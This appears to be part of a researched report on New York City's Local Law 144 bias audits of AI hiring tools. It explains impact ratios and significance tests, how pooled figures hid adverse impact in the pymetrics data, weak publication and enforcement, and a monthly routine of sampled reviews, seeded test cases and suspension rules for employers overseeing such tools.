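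The law applies to employers in the city, including for remote jobs that mainly report to an office there. It places no duties on vendors, although they usually control the model and the data that an auditor needs.

The definition of a covered tool begins with "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling", as CIO Dive quotes it. The tool must also replace a person's discretion or "substantially assist" it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) lists the three ways a tool can meet this second condition under the city's rules: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

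Two employers could therefore use the same model and have different duties. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, needs an audit. One that gives the score 30% and the interview 40% can argue that it doesn't. That argument is weak if applicants with low scores never reach the interview, because the score is then the only factor in rejecting them. But the employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision.

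Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so it is hard to predict what an employer would owe.

The law also sets no pass mark. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that the city's guidance doesn't require any action on the results, so an employer can publish an audit that shows a large gap and keep using the tool. This would be risky because the employer would have published evidence for a disparate-impact claim. New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise such claims expressly.

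### How an auditor measures a gap

For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. US federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but being above or below the threshold doesn't by itself establish whether a tool discriminates.

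The auditor can also test whether chance could explain the gap. If the two groups have selection rates s₁ and s₂ and contain n₁ and n₂ applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The denominator is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. If the tool treated both groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the example, p is 0.45 and z is 1.4, so chance could easily explain the gap.

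Local Law 144 requires the rates and the ratios, but not this test. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the law requires the auditor to compare the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

This can be misleading if the employer's cut-off is far from the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 of the men (52%) and 96 of the women (48%) score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But the employer interviews only the top 40, who include 28 men and 12 women. That is 14% of the men and 6% of the women, for a ratio of 0.43 and a z of 2.7. The published audit would contain only the 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits often rely on measures that don't match how employers use the tools.

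### How pooling hides a gap

An auditor who combines several jobs can miss a gap even with the right measure. Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill a warehouse job and a finance job:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 0.93 (white applicants) | 1.2 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 0.55 (Black applicants) | 4.3 |
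| Both together | 310 of 500 (62%) | 295 of 500 (59%) | 0.95 (white applicants) | 1.0 |

In finance, the ratio is 30/55 = 0.55. The tool recommended 195 of 400 finance applicants, so p in the significance test is 0.4875. The denominator is √(0.4875 × 0.5125 × (1/100 + 1/300)), or about 0.058. Dividing the gap of 0.25 by this gives a z of about 4.3, which would almost never occur by chance. If the tool had recommended Black finance applicants at the same rate as white ones, 25 more would have gone forward. In the combined figures, however, Black applicants do slightly better than white ones.

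The finance gap is invisible in the combined rates mainly because 80% of the Black applicants but only 40% of the white applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends most people. The Black applicants' small lead in the warehouse job matters less. If the tool had recommended 70% of both groups there, the combined rates would be 62% and 61%, and the finance gap would still be invisible.

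Splitting the figures by job leaves fewer applicants in each, so larger gaps can arise by chance. It therefore makes sense to report both the combined and per-job figures, and to collect more data on any job with a low ratio and few applicants.

### Adverse impact at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues found the same pattern in the pymetrics records, which cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

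Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so the results met the four-fifths rule for every group. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier study that also pooled positions. The records contain roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants, so chance can't explain even the pooled gap, but the rule tolerates differences of that size.

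Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines are meant to be applied to each job separately, so they also tested individual positions. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, which left 772 where they could test for adverse impact on Black applicants. In 136 of these (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

Some of the 136 could be false alarms. A test with a 5% error rate, run on 772 positions, should produce about 39 significant gaps even if the tool treats everyone alike, though not all of those gaps would fall below 0.8 or go against Black applicants. To limit false alarms, Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the positions, starting with the one whose gap is least likely to arise by chance, and sets a limit on that probability for each. The limit is 0.05/772 for the first position,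 2 × 0.05/772 for the second, and so on. The method counts the gaps as significant for every position down to the last one that falls below its limit. On average, at most about 5% of these should be false alarms.

After the correction, 82 of the positions tested (10.6%) still showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5.3% of 883 positions still showed it for Asian applicants. The uncorrected count may still matter in court, because an agency could investigate one employer with a suspicious ratio without testing hundreds of others.

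The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If pymetrics had recommended applicants of every group for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

Even grouping similar jobs hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants after the correction, but the ratio for the whole occupation was 0.81. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an overall ratio below 0.8, and that result is based on eight positions for Black applicants.

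Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, says the AI "discriminated" in these positions. That goes slightly further than the evidence supports, because Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict performance. Their study therefore can't settle whether an employer could defend the results as job-related.

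### What the pymetrics study could not see

Almost 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated adverse impact as a result, because they excluded positions with too few applicants of known race and didn't count affected applicants who hadn't stated their race. They probably did undercount the people affected, but it is less certain that they underestimated the size of the gaps, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

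The study also covers only one vendor and one kind of test. Its results show that pooled figures can hide adverse impact, but not how often this happens with software that reads résumés or scores interviews. The records end in 2022, before most applicants had a chatbot to help them. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal role and American racial categories may not fit well.

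An earlier audit, which pymetrics paid for, reached a more favourable result. According to Bommasani and colleagues, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both results can be right, because a model can meet a fairness constraint on its training data and still produce unequal results among the people who later apply for a particular job.

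Seven models are also a small sample. If 10.6% of models have a problem, there is about a 46% chance (0.894^7) that seven picked at random are all free of it. Even a perfect audit of those seven would therefore have been weak evidence about the hundreds of other models pymetrics built. The later study was stronger mainly because it used real applicants and covered far more positions.

New York's guidance would not have required an auditor to find the problem. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position. An auditor could have published the pooled figures for pymetrics, which were all above 0.8.

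### How many employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues report that 155 students, acting as job seekers, searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the city began enforcing the law. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may have sent notices by email, posted its audit somewhere hard to find, or done an audit and kept the results to itself. Someone looking at the employer's website can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They can count the employers that complied, but can't tell how many of the others broke the law.

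Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 would be $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, though iTutorGroup settled one for less, at $365,000. Publishing a bad ratio also makes a lawsuit more likely, and an employer that publishes nothing pays a penalty only if somebody notices.

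This may explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that the earlier study's audits contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. If employers with low ratios tend not to publish them, this figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Auditors or employers may also choose the data that give the best result, which some researchers call "discrimination-hacking". Nobody has shown how common either practice is.

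Gerchick and colleagues later tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, though an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may never score anyone, so the gap overstates the number of missing audits, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

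The city keeps no central collection of audits, so the researchers had to look through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. An applicant could then no longer compare the two to see whether the tool had become less fair.

Many reports also lacked information needed to interpret the ratios. Some combined data without explanation, or used "test data" instead of the tool's decisions about real applicants. Missing demographic data was also common, and Gerchick and colleagues show that it could often turn an apparent pass into a violation of the four-fifths rule.

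Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 600 don't state their race. Among the rest, the tool recommends 50 of 100 Black applicants and 165 of 300 white applicants. Those rates are 50% and 55%, and their ratio is 0.91. Suppose the other 600 are 100 Black applicants, 30 of them recommended, and 500 white applicants, 275 of them recommended. The rates for all 1,000 applicants are then 40% and 55%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. The missing data could also have raised the ratio. The published ratio would be 0.91 in either case, so an audit report should state how many applicants it left out.

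### The state's audit of the city

New York State's Comptroller examined how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

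City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. One company could have had several problems, so fewer than 17 employers may have been in breach. Still, the city found so many fewer problems than the state that its review is a poor guide to whether employers are complying.

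The city had relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years. Even people who wanted to complain might not have reached the right office, since officials correctly routed only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls. A larger problem is that applicants often don't know an employer has used AI (Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). An employer that breaks the law by sending no notice also keeps applicants from learning that they have something to complain about. According to the newsletter, officials had particular trouble finding violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

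The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. Since then it has gained staff and a more active commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

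These people could do much of what the earlier reviews failed to do, such as comparing job postings with published audits and recalculating suspicious ratios. But they also enforce many other laws. WilmerHale describes a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay, but mentions Local Law 144 only as an example of a law the department enforces. It is also unclear how far investigators can go when an employer claims its tool isn't covered. The commissioner has subpoena power under the city's consumer protection law, but Wright and colleagues found no power in Local Law 144 itself to investigate without a complaint.

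In October 2026 the department and two other city agencies issued a policy statement that a company "cannot avoid responsibility for violations of law because of reliance on an algorithm", as quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The statement makes it harder for an employer to blame its software, but doesn't change which tools need an audit or what the audit must contain.

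The audit rules appear unchanged. The planned changes to consumer protection rules in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) cover matters such as hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral costs, not hiring tools. However, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

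### What a perfect audit would still miss

Even if every employer published an audit with complete data for each job, the audits would not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would look fair, and individual errors would not be visible in the totals.

Age and disability are missing too, because Local Law 144 covers only sex and race or ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes the law's narrow focus partly to industry lobbying. An audit under this law would not have reported iTutorGroup's alleged age limit. The software might not even have needed an audit if it only applied a fixed rule.

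Employers that know applicants' dates of birth could fairly easily add age to the audit. Disability would be harder to add because many applicants don't disclose one. A timed game may also disadvantage someone with a hand tremor but not someone who uses a wheelchair, so a single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide that disadvantage, just as a pooled ratio for several jobs can. An employer would probably learn more by testing the game with people who have different disabilities.

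An audit also evaluates the tool separately from the rest of the hiring process. Recruiters may widen or narrow a gap when they choose among the recommended applicants, and those choices don't appear in the tool's selection rates. The law doesn't cover scheduling, discipline or dismissal either, so a New York employer can use software to choose whom to lay off without this kind of audit.

Some people may also be shut out by many employers at once. Among people who applied to four positions that used pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation, according to Bommasani and colleagues. If the four results had been unrelated and each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with less than 0.1% under the same assumptions.

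One reason is that pymetrics reused the same game records for several applications, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. To see whether this pattern also occurs without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company turned down was close to what independent decisions would produce.

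A bias audit compares groups at one employer or vendor, so it can't show whether the same person is rejected in one application after another. Some people may be rejected repeatedly because they lack skills that many jobs require. But when Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so those who had received only rejections might have been accepted elsewhere.

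Finally, a yearly audit can miss a change that happens between audits. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of men all year and 60% of women until the end of October, when a vendor update lowers the women's rate to 40%. If equal numbers apply each month, the women's rate for the calendar year is 56.7% and their impact ratio is 0.94, but the ratio for November and December is 0.67. Unless someone also checks the monthly figures, the employer could publish the 0.94 in January and rely on that audit for months while the tool continues to recommend women at the lower rate.

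## How can an employer check decisions month after month?

An employer that wants to notice a bad vendor update within weeks has to assign someone to look for it. That person needs a random sample of decisions, a way to tell whether the reviewers are paying attention, and written rules for stopping the tool. The best evidence for this routine comes from airports and hospitals, and parts of the routine rest only on arithmetic or judgment.

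### An owner who can stop the tool

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which she may lack if she is exhausted or bored. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

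These conditions come from an argument rather than an experiment, but they help show what is wrong with a particular job. A recruiter with 20 seconds per file lacks epistemic access, and if she can't change the pace or the threshold, she also lacks causal power. An HR director who bought the tool and earns a bonus for the hours it saves has causal power, but every problem she finds costs her money. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates.

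The owner should therefore be a named person who can suspend the tool without asking permission and whose targets don't depend on the savings it produces. Better working conditions are not a substitute for these safeguards. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), more satisfying oversight work could encourage the right intentions, but it may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

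Having a real choice may also affect how overseers see their role. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. These results describe participants' feelings and don't show that people with more power catch more mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring example in which software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, using a system that warns of bad audio and transcription errors, and may ignore the score. A technician monitors the results as a whole, and compliance officers decide whether reported problems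 are fairness issues. The technician and the compliance officers may each stop the software.

Writing down these roles revealed a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, with each overseer leaving a problem to another. The hiring manager in the example also has to fill jobs quickly, although Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output without much thought. A single owner with no hiring targets would reduce both risks. Other people still have work to do, and the following division is a judgment that an employer could reasonably change:

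| Who | Regular task | Power over the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Reads the monthly results and follows up every open problem | Suspends it, for all jobs or only some |
| HR | Reviews sampled cases and finds out missing facts | Sets aside the result in a single case |
| IT | Logs versions, thresholds and updates | Stops it if it malfunctions |
| Legal | Decides whether a problem triggers a legal duty | Can require a suspension |
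| Internal audit | Repeats a few reviews and confirms that the others took place | None, but reports directly to the board |
| Board | Sees error counts, suspensions and overdue checks every quarter | Decides whether to keep the tool |
| Worker representatives | See the totals and pass on complaints | Can demand a written answer from the owner |

Paperwork can discourage reviewers from overriding the tool. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report after each override may leave a wrong result alone if they doubt they can explain the override well. The owner could ask for a one-line reason for every decision, so that agreeing with the tool takes as much writing as disagreeing.

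### A random sample of rejections

The formula behind the 3/n rule also shows how many decisions to sample. If a share p of them is wrong, a random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake when its size is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise only half of the mistakes in front of them, so p/2 replaces p:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample needed if reviewers recognise every mistake | Sample needed if they recognise half |
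|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The formula applies to a large stream of decisions. If a vacancy produced only 40 rejections, someone can simply read all 40.

Suppose again that an employer gets 12,000 applications a year and its tool rejects 5,000 of them, or about 417 a month. Each month, the employer draws 60 of those rejections at random. A reviewer spends six minutes on each, twice as long as an ordinary reading, because she has to compare the file with the job requirements and write down her judgment. The work takes 6 hours a month, or 72 hours a year.

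If 5% of a month's rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If only 1% are wrong, it takes five months of samples to reach the same chance. A single mistake is a reason to look further, but it isn't enough to estimate the error rate closely, because one mistake in 60 is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to nearly 8%.

The sample consists of rejections because interviews usually reveal weak applicants who scored high. Software should pick the files at random, since a recruiter may choose ones that are near the threshold or easy to read. A random sample will still include few people from small groups. If a tenth of the rejected applicants are over 55, the sample will include about six of them a month and 72 a year. A year's files are enough to detect a 5% error rate in that group, but one month's are not. The employer could draw extra files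 from the group if it has reason to worry.

An employer whose system recommends 30 dismissals a year should investigate each one before acting on it, because there are few of them and each mistake takes away someone's job. For shift schedules, it is probably enough to check a sample and give workers a quick way to complain.

The owner also needs monthly totals for each stage of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited seven stages of recruitment at a public employment agency, from automated processing to the employer's decision. Small disadvantages can add up across stages, since an applicant who is slightly less likely to appear in search results may also be less likely to get a human review. The audit found that fairness results changed over time, so a single check can become outdated.

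### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees the system's "do not recommend" before opening a file isn't giving an independent opinion. The employer can hide the recommendation until she has saved her own judgment. Medical researchers have tested this approach, with mixed results.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), clinicians who assessed medical images before seeing an AI's findings relied less on its wrong advice. One earlier study it reviews found only marginal gains in accuracy when people judged first, and another found no difference in performance whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's output. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who judge first make less use of the AI's advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

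People who have their own opinion can still be anchored, meaning that a first number or suggestion pulls their later judgments towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates with those they made with an AI's help. In the assisted estimates, the experts gave the AI's suggestion almost as much weight as their own assessment, whether the suggestion made the estimate better or worse. They relied on it more under time pressure.

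The employer needs the monthly sample to measure how often an informed person disagrees with the tool. The score can't influence a judgment that the reviewer saved before seeing it, so the software should lock that first judgment and record any later change separately. For this purpose, the employer doesn't have to know whether judging before or after seeing the score leads to better final decisions.

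When a reviewer and the tool disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose the tool is wrong about 5% of applicants and reviewers are wrong about 28%, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters were without a tool. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer and the tool will disagree on 18 of the 60 files, and the tool will be wrong in about two of those. A second reviewer would have to look at all 18, which takes nearly two hours.

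The second reviewer could be wrong too, so the employer should define a mistake in a way that someone can verify. For example, the tool made a mistake if it rejected an applicant for lacking a qualification when she has every one that the advertisement requires. A reviewer may still want to invite a rejected applicant who seems promising, but that impression alone doesn't make the rejection a mistake.

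### Seeded test cases

Airports have long tested security screeners with planted cases. At many checkpoints, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a test. Real weapons are so rare that screeners get worse at spotting them, and the planted images are also meant to counteract this.

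Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted-image tests of 728 screeners over four years at a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted cases can therefore give some indication of how well people check.

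It takes many tests to judge one person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.7 took 125 tests per screener on average, and reaching 0.8 took 214. If r₁ is the reliability of one set of tests, a set k times as long has a reliability of

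r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁).

An employer with five reviewers might plant ten cases a month, so each reviewer gets 24 a year. Then k is 24/125, or 0.19, and the reliability is only about 0.31, assuming that reviewers differ as much as the screeners did. The employer shouldn't discipline anyone based on a score that unreliable. It can still judge the team, because the five reviewers together get 120 cases a year. If they catch 72, or 60%, the team's true catch rate is probably between 51% and 69%.

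The planted cases also have to be difficult and realistic. At the airport, the average score rose over the years until many screeners were close to the maximum, which made the scores less useful for comparing them. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the planted images. Earlier research at an international airport found that screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. In the four-year study, screeners caught a larger share of planted items than of real ones. An HR team that catches 60% of planted mistakes may likewise catch fewer than 60% of real ones.

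In HR, an employer would write a made-up application that clearly meets the requirements, attach a low score and see whether the reviewer objects. The employer should tell reviewers that such tests exist, just as the screeners knew about theirs, and remove the made-up applicants before anyone invites them or counts them in the statistics. It should also plant some cases in which the tool is right, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by disagreeing with everything.

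An employer can also test the tool with made-up applications. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) created 210 résumés for 14 jobs, each with a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications. Fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and pairs of résumés. Four language models then assessed the résumés in several ways. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended partly on which one came first.

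An employer could also give the tool the same candidate's information in two writing styles. Alsayed did this with interview answers, writing standard, conversational and concise versions of each that were meant to contain the same evidence. If the tool recommends the candidate based on only one version, the employer has probably found a fault, unless the job requires that style of communication.

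### What an override rate near zero means

Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 of a tool's recommendations a month and reject two. Their override rate is 0.2% whether the tool made only those two mistakes or made 50 and the reviewers missed the other 48.

Ten planted mistakes would probably show which group of reviewers an employer has. The first group would catch nearly all of them, and the second, which catches 4% of mistakes, would probably catch one or none. The test also reveals when nobody opens the files of low-ranked applicants, because the reviewers will miss every strong applicant planted there.

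An employer shouldn't set a target for overrides, because a higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better decisions and a reviewer could meet the target by rejecting recommendations at random. Roy and colleagues cite research from 2018 that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter employee tenure. Those managers may have overruled sound recommendations. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may even overrule a system to feel needed.

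Employers can also use the catch rate to roughly estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss. If reviewers correct six real mistakes in a month and catch 60% of planted ones, the tool probably made about ten mistakes, and reviewers missed about four. The true numbers are probably higher if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones.

### Letting some rejected applicants through

Blind review shows what a person thinks of a rejected file, but not how the applicant would have done. To find that out, the employer has to let a few rejected applicants continue. It could pick 1% of them at random, which is 50 of the 5,000 rejected each year, and interview them like anyone else. The interviewers shouldn't know which applicants these are, because they might be stricter with someone the tool had rejected.

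Suppose an employer interviews 600 applicants the tool recommended and 50 it did not, and 30% of the recommended group pass. If only 10% of the other group pass, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the tool is probably finding better candidates. If 28% pass, the tool may be adding very little, but with 50 people the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The employer would need several years of results to detect a modest benefit. It would also learn more by comparing the later work of the people it hired.

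The case for this measure is mainly statistical, since random selection is a dependable way to fill in the missing outcomes. The employer should draw only from applicants who meet the job's legal requirements, such as a licence for a driving job. It also can't fire a few employees at random to check whether the tool was right to keep them.

Some recommended applicants might object that an applicant chosen at random took their place. The employer can avoid this by adding interviews instead of replacing any. At 45 minutes each, 50 extra interviews a year take about 38 hours of an interviewer's time.

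### Retesting after an update

Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as something that depends on the whole set-up, including the screening rules, the prompts and the form of the result, not just the language model. On that view, an employer that changes a prompt or switches from scores to pass-or-fail verdicts needs to retest the tool, even if the vendor hasn't changed the model.

An employer can retest the tool quickly by running a fixed set of 200 made-up applications through it before and after a change and comparing the results. If 12 results differ, a reviewer reads only those 12 applications, which takes 72 minutes at six minutes each. If none differ, the 3/n rule suggests that the change affects fewer than about 1.5% of similar applications. The employer should not share the set with the vendor, who could adjust the tool to do well on it.

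The fixed set can reveal changes in the software but not in the applicants, because its applications stay the same. Only new samples can reveal, for example, that applicants have started writing their letters with a chatbot. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* therefore recommends audits at least every quarter, as well as after an update. It also recommends recording the software version, settings and thresholds behind each decision. Vendors may not keep old versions, so the employer should save the results of each test run to compare with the next.

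The paper didn't test these recommendations. They also depend on a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates, since an employer can't retest after an update that the vendor never mentions. Without that requirement, the employer could run the fixed set every month and look for unexpected changes.

### Written limits

The owner should decide in advance which results will require stopping the tool, because once a bad result arrives, managers with vacancies to fill will have good reasons to treat it as an exception.

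For example, the employer might suspend automatic rejections whenever reviewers confirm at least three mistakes in a monthly sample of 60. If reviewers recognise every mistake, the binomial distribution gives the chance that this rule will stop the tool:

| Share of rejections that are wrong | Chance of a suspension in any one month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 95% |

If the tool gets 1% of decisions wrong and the employer can tolerate that rate, the employer would suspend it unnecessarily about once every four years. If the tool gets 5% wrong, the employer would have an 83% chance of suspending it within two months. Suspending the tool after a single mistake would stop it in about 45% of months even at a 1% error rate, and people would soon stop taking the rule seriously. Someone should still investigate a single mistake.

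Some problems should stop the tool the first time they are found. An unlawful age limit should, because the same rule will keep rejecting applicants. So should an unannounced update, at least until someone has run the retest. If reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted cases, the employer should stop relying on them to correct the tool until it has found out why. They may need more time rather than more training. These limits are matters of judgment, and an employer that uses a tool for dismissals should set stricter ones.

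Suspending the tool is realistic only if the employer can hire without it. In this example, recruiters would have to read the 417 applications a month that the tool would otherwise reject, which would take about 21 hours at three minutes each. The owner should know in advance who will do this. Otherwise, the employer may keep a faulty tool running because it has no alternative.

The contract should also cover corrections. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* advises employers and vendors to agree on who fixes each kind of problem, how quickly, and who pays. This matters because the employer often can't change the model and the vendor often can't change the employer's settings.

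### From one complaint to everyone affected

When the warehouse worker complains about her dismissal, her supervisor confirms that the scanner was broken. The employer reinstates her. But the productivity software may also have issued warnings to people who used the same scanner on other shifts. The owner should find out who they were, remove the warnings and look for other scanners with similar gaps in their records.

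One hiring error can also lead an employer to others. If an applicant shows that the software missed a forklift licence in her two-column CV, the employer can search for other two-column CVs that the same version processed. Suppose it finds 400, and 30 results change when it reruns them after the repair. Those 30 people never complained, and most of them couldn't have known that anything was wrong. The employer should review their applications and contact anyone it would still like to interview.

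An employer can trace complaints this way only if it has kept the applications, knows which software version assessed them, and records complaints in one place. If three applicants complain to three different recruiters, each recruiter may see an isolated problem. The case for tracing complaints rests on practical judgment, but the work involved is a small drawback compared with waiting for 30 separate complaints that will probably never arrive.

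### Cost, privacy and fairness

The monthly routine in this example takes about 16 hours:

| Task | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review | 60 rejections at 6 minutes | 6.0 |
| Second review of disagreements | 18 files at 6 minutes | 1.8 |
| Seeded test cases | 10 files at 6 minutes | 1.0 |
| Random advancement | About 4 interviews at 45 minutes | 3.1 |
| Owner's work | Reading results, logs and complaints | 4.0 |

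These checks take about 190 hours a year, not counting retests, investigations or the time needed to write the made-up applications. That is nearly a third of the maximum 600 hours the tool could save. An employer that can't spare that much time could drop the random interviews first, because they yield the least information per hour in the first year. It should keep the sample of rejections, because otherwise nobody looks at those applicants.

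The checks also create privacy risks because more people read applications and the employer keeps more records for longer. The employer can reduce these risks by hiding names during the blind review, deleting individual files when it no longer needs them and keeping only monthly totals. Made-up applications contain no real person's data, but the results of seeded tests are data about the reviewers, who may reasonably worry that the employer will use the results to discipline them. Worker representatives could agree with the employer that it will report only team results.

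Giving only 720 of the 5,000 rejected applicants a second look each year can be defended as fair because the draw gives each of them a similar chance of selection. The others also benefit if a mistake in the sample helps the employer find a wider fault. Correcting a mistake only for the applicant in the sample would be much harder to defend.

### Small employers

A company that receives 300 applications a year might use a tool to reject 125 of them. At six minutes each, someone can review all 125 rejections in 12.5 hours, so the company doesn't need a sampling formula. Reading all 300 applications at the ordinary three minutes each would take 15 hours, so the company might do better to use the tool only to decide which applications to read first.

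A small employer will have too few cases to compare groups reliably, and it may have little technical help. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, reviewed eight products that let people without much technical knowledge build prediction models, and found few built-in ways to monitor bias after adoption. Free software such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn can calculate differences between groups, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that users have to assemble the audit process themselves.

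Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point to free UK government guidance on buying and using AI in recruitment, and to free guidelines and training for HR staff from an EU project called FINDHR. They also warn that employers may struggle to oversee a tool if its vendor lacks technical information about the language model inside it. A small company has little power to demand that information, but it can ask for notice of updates and for combined results from all the vendor's customers.

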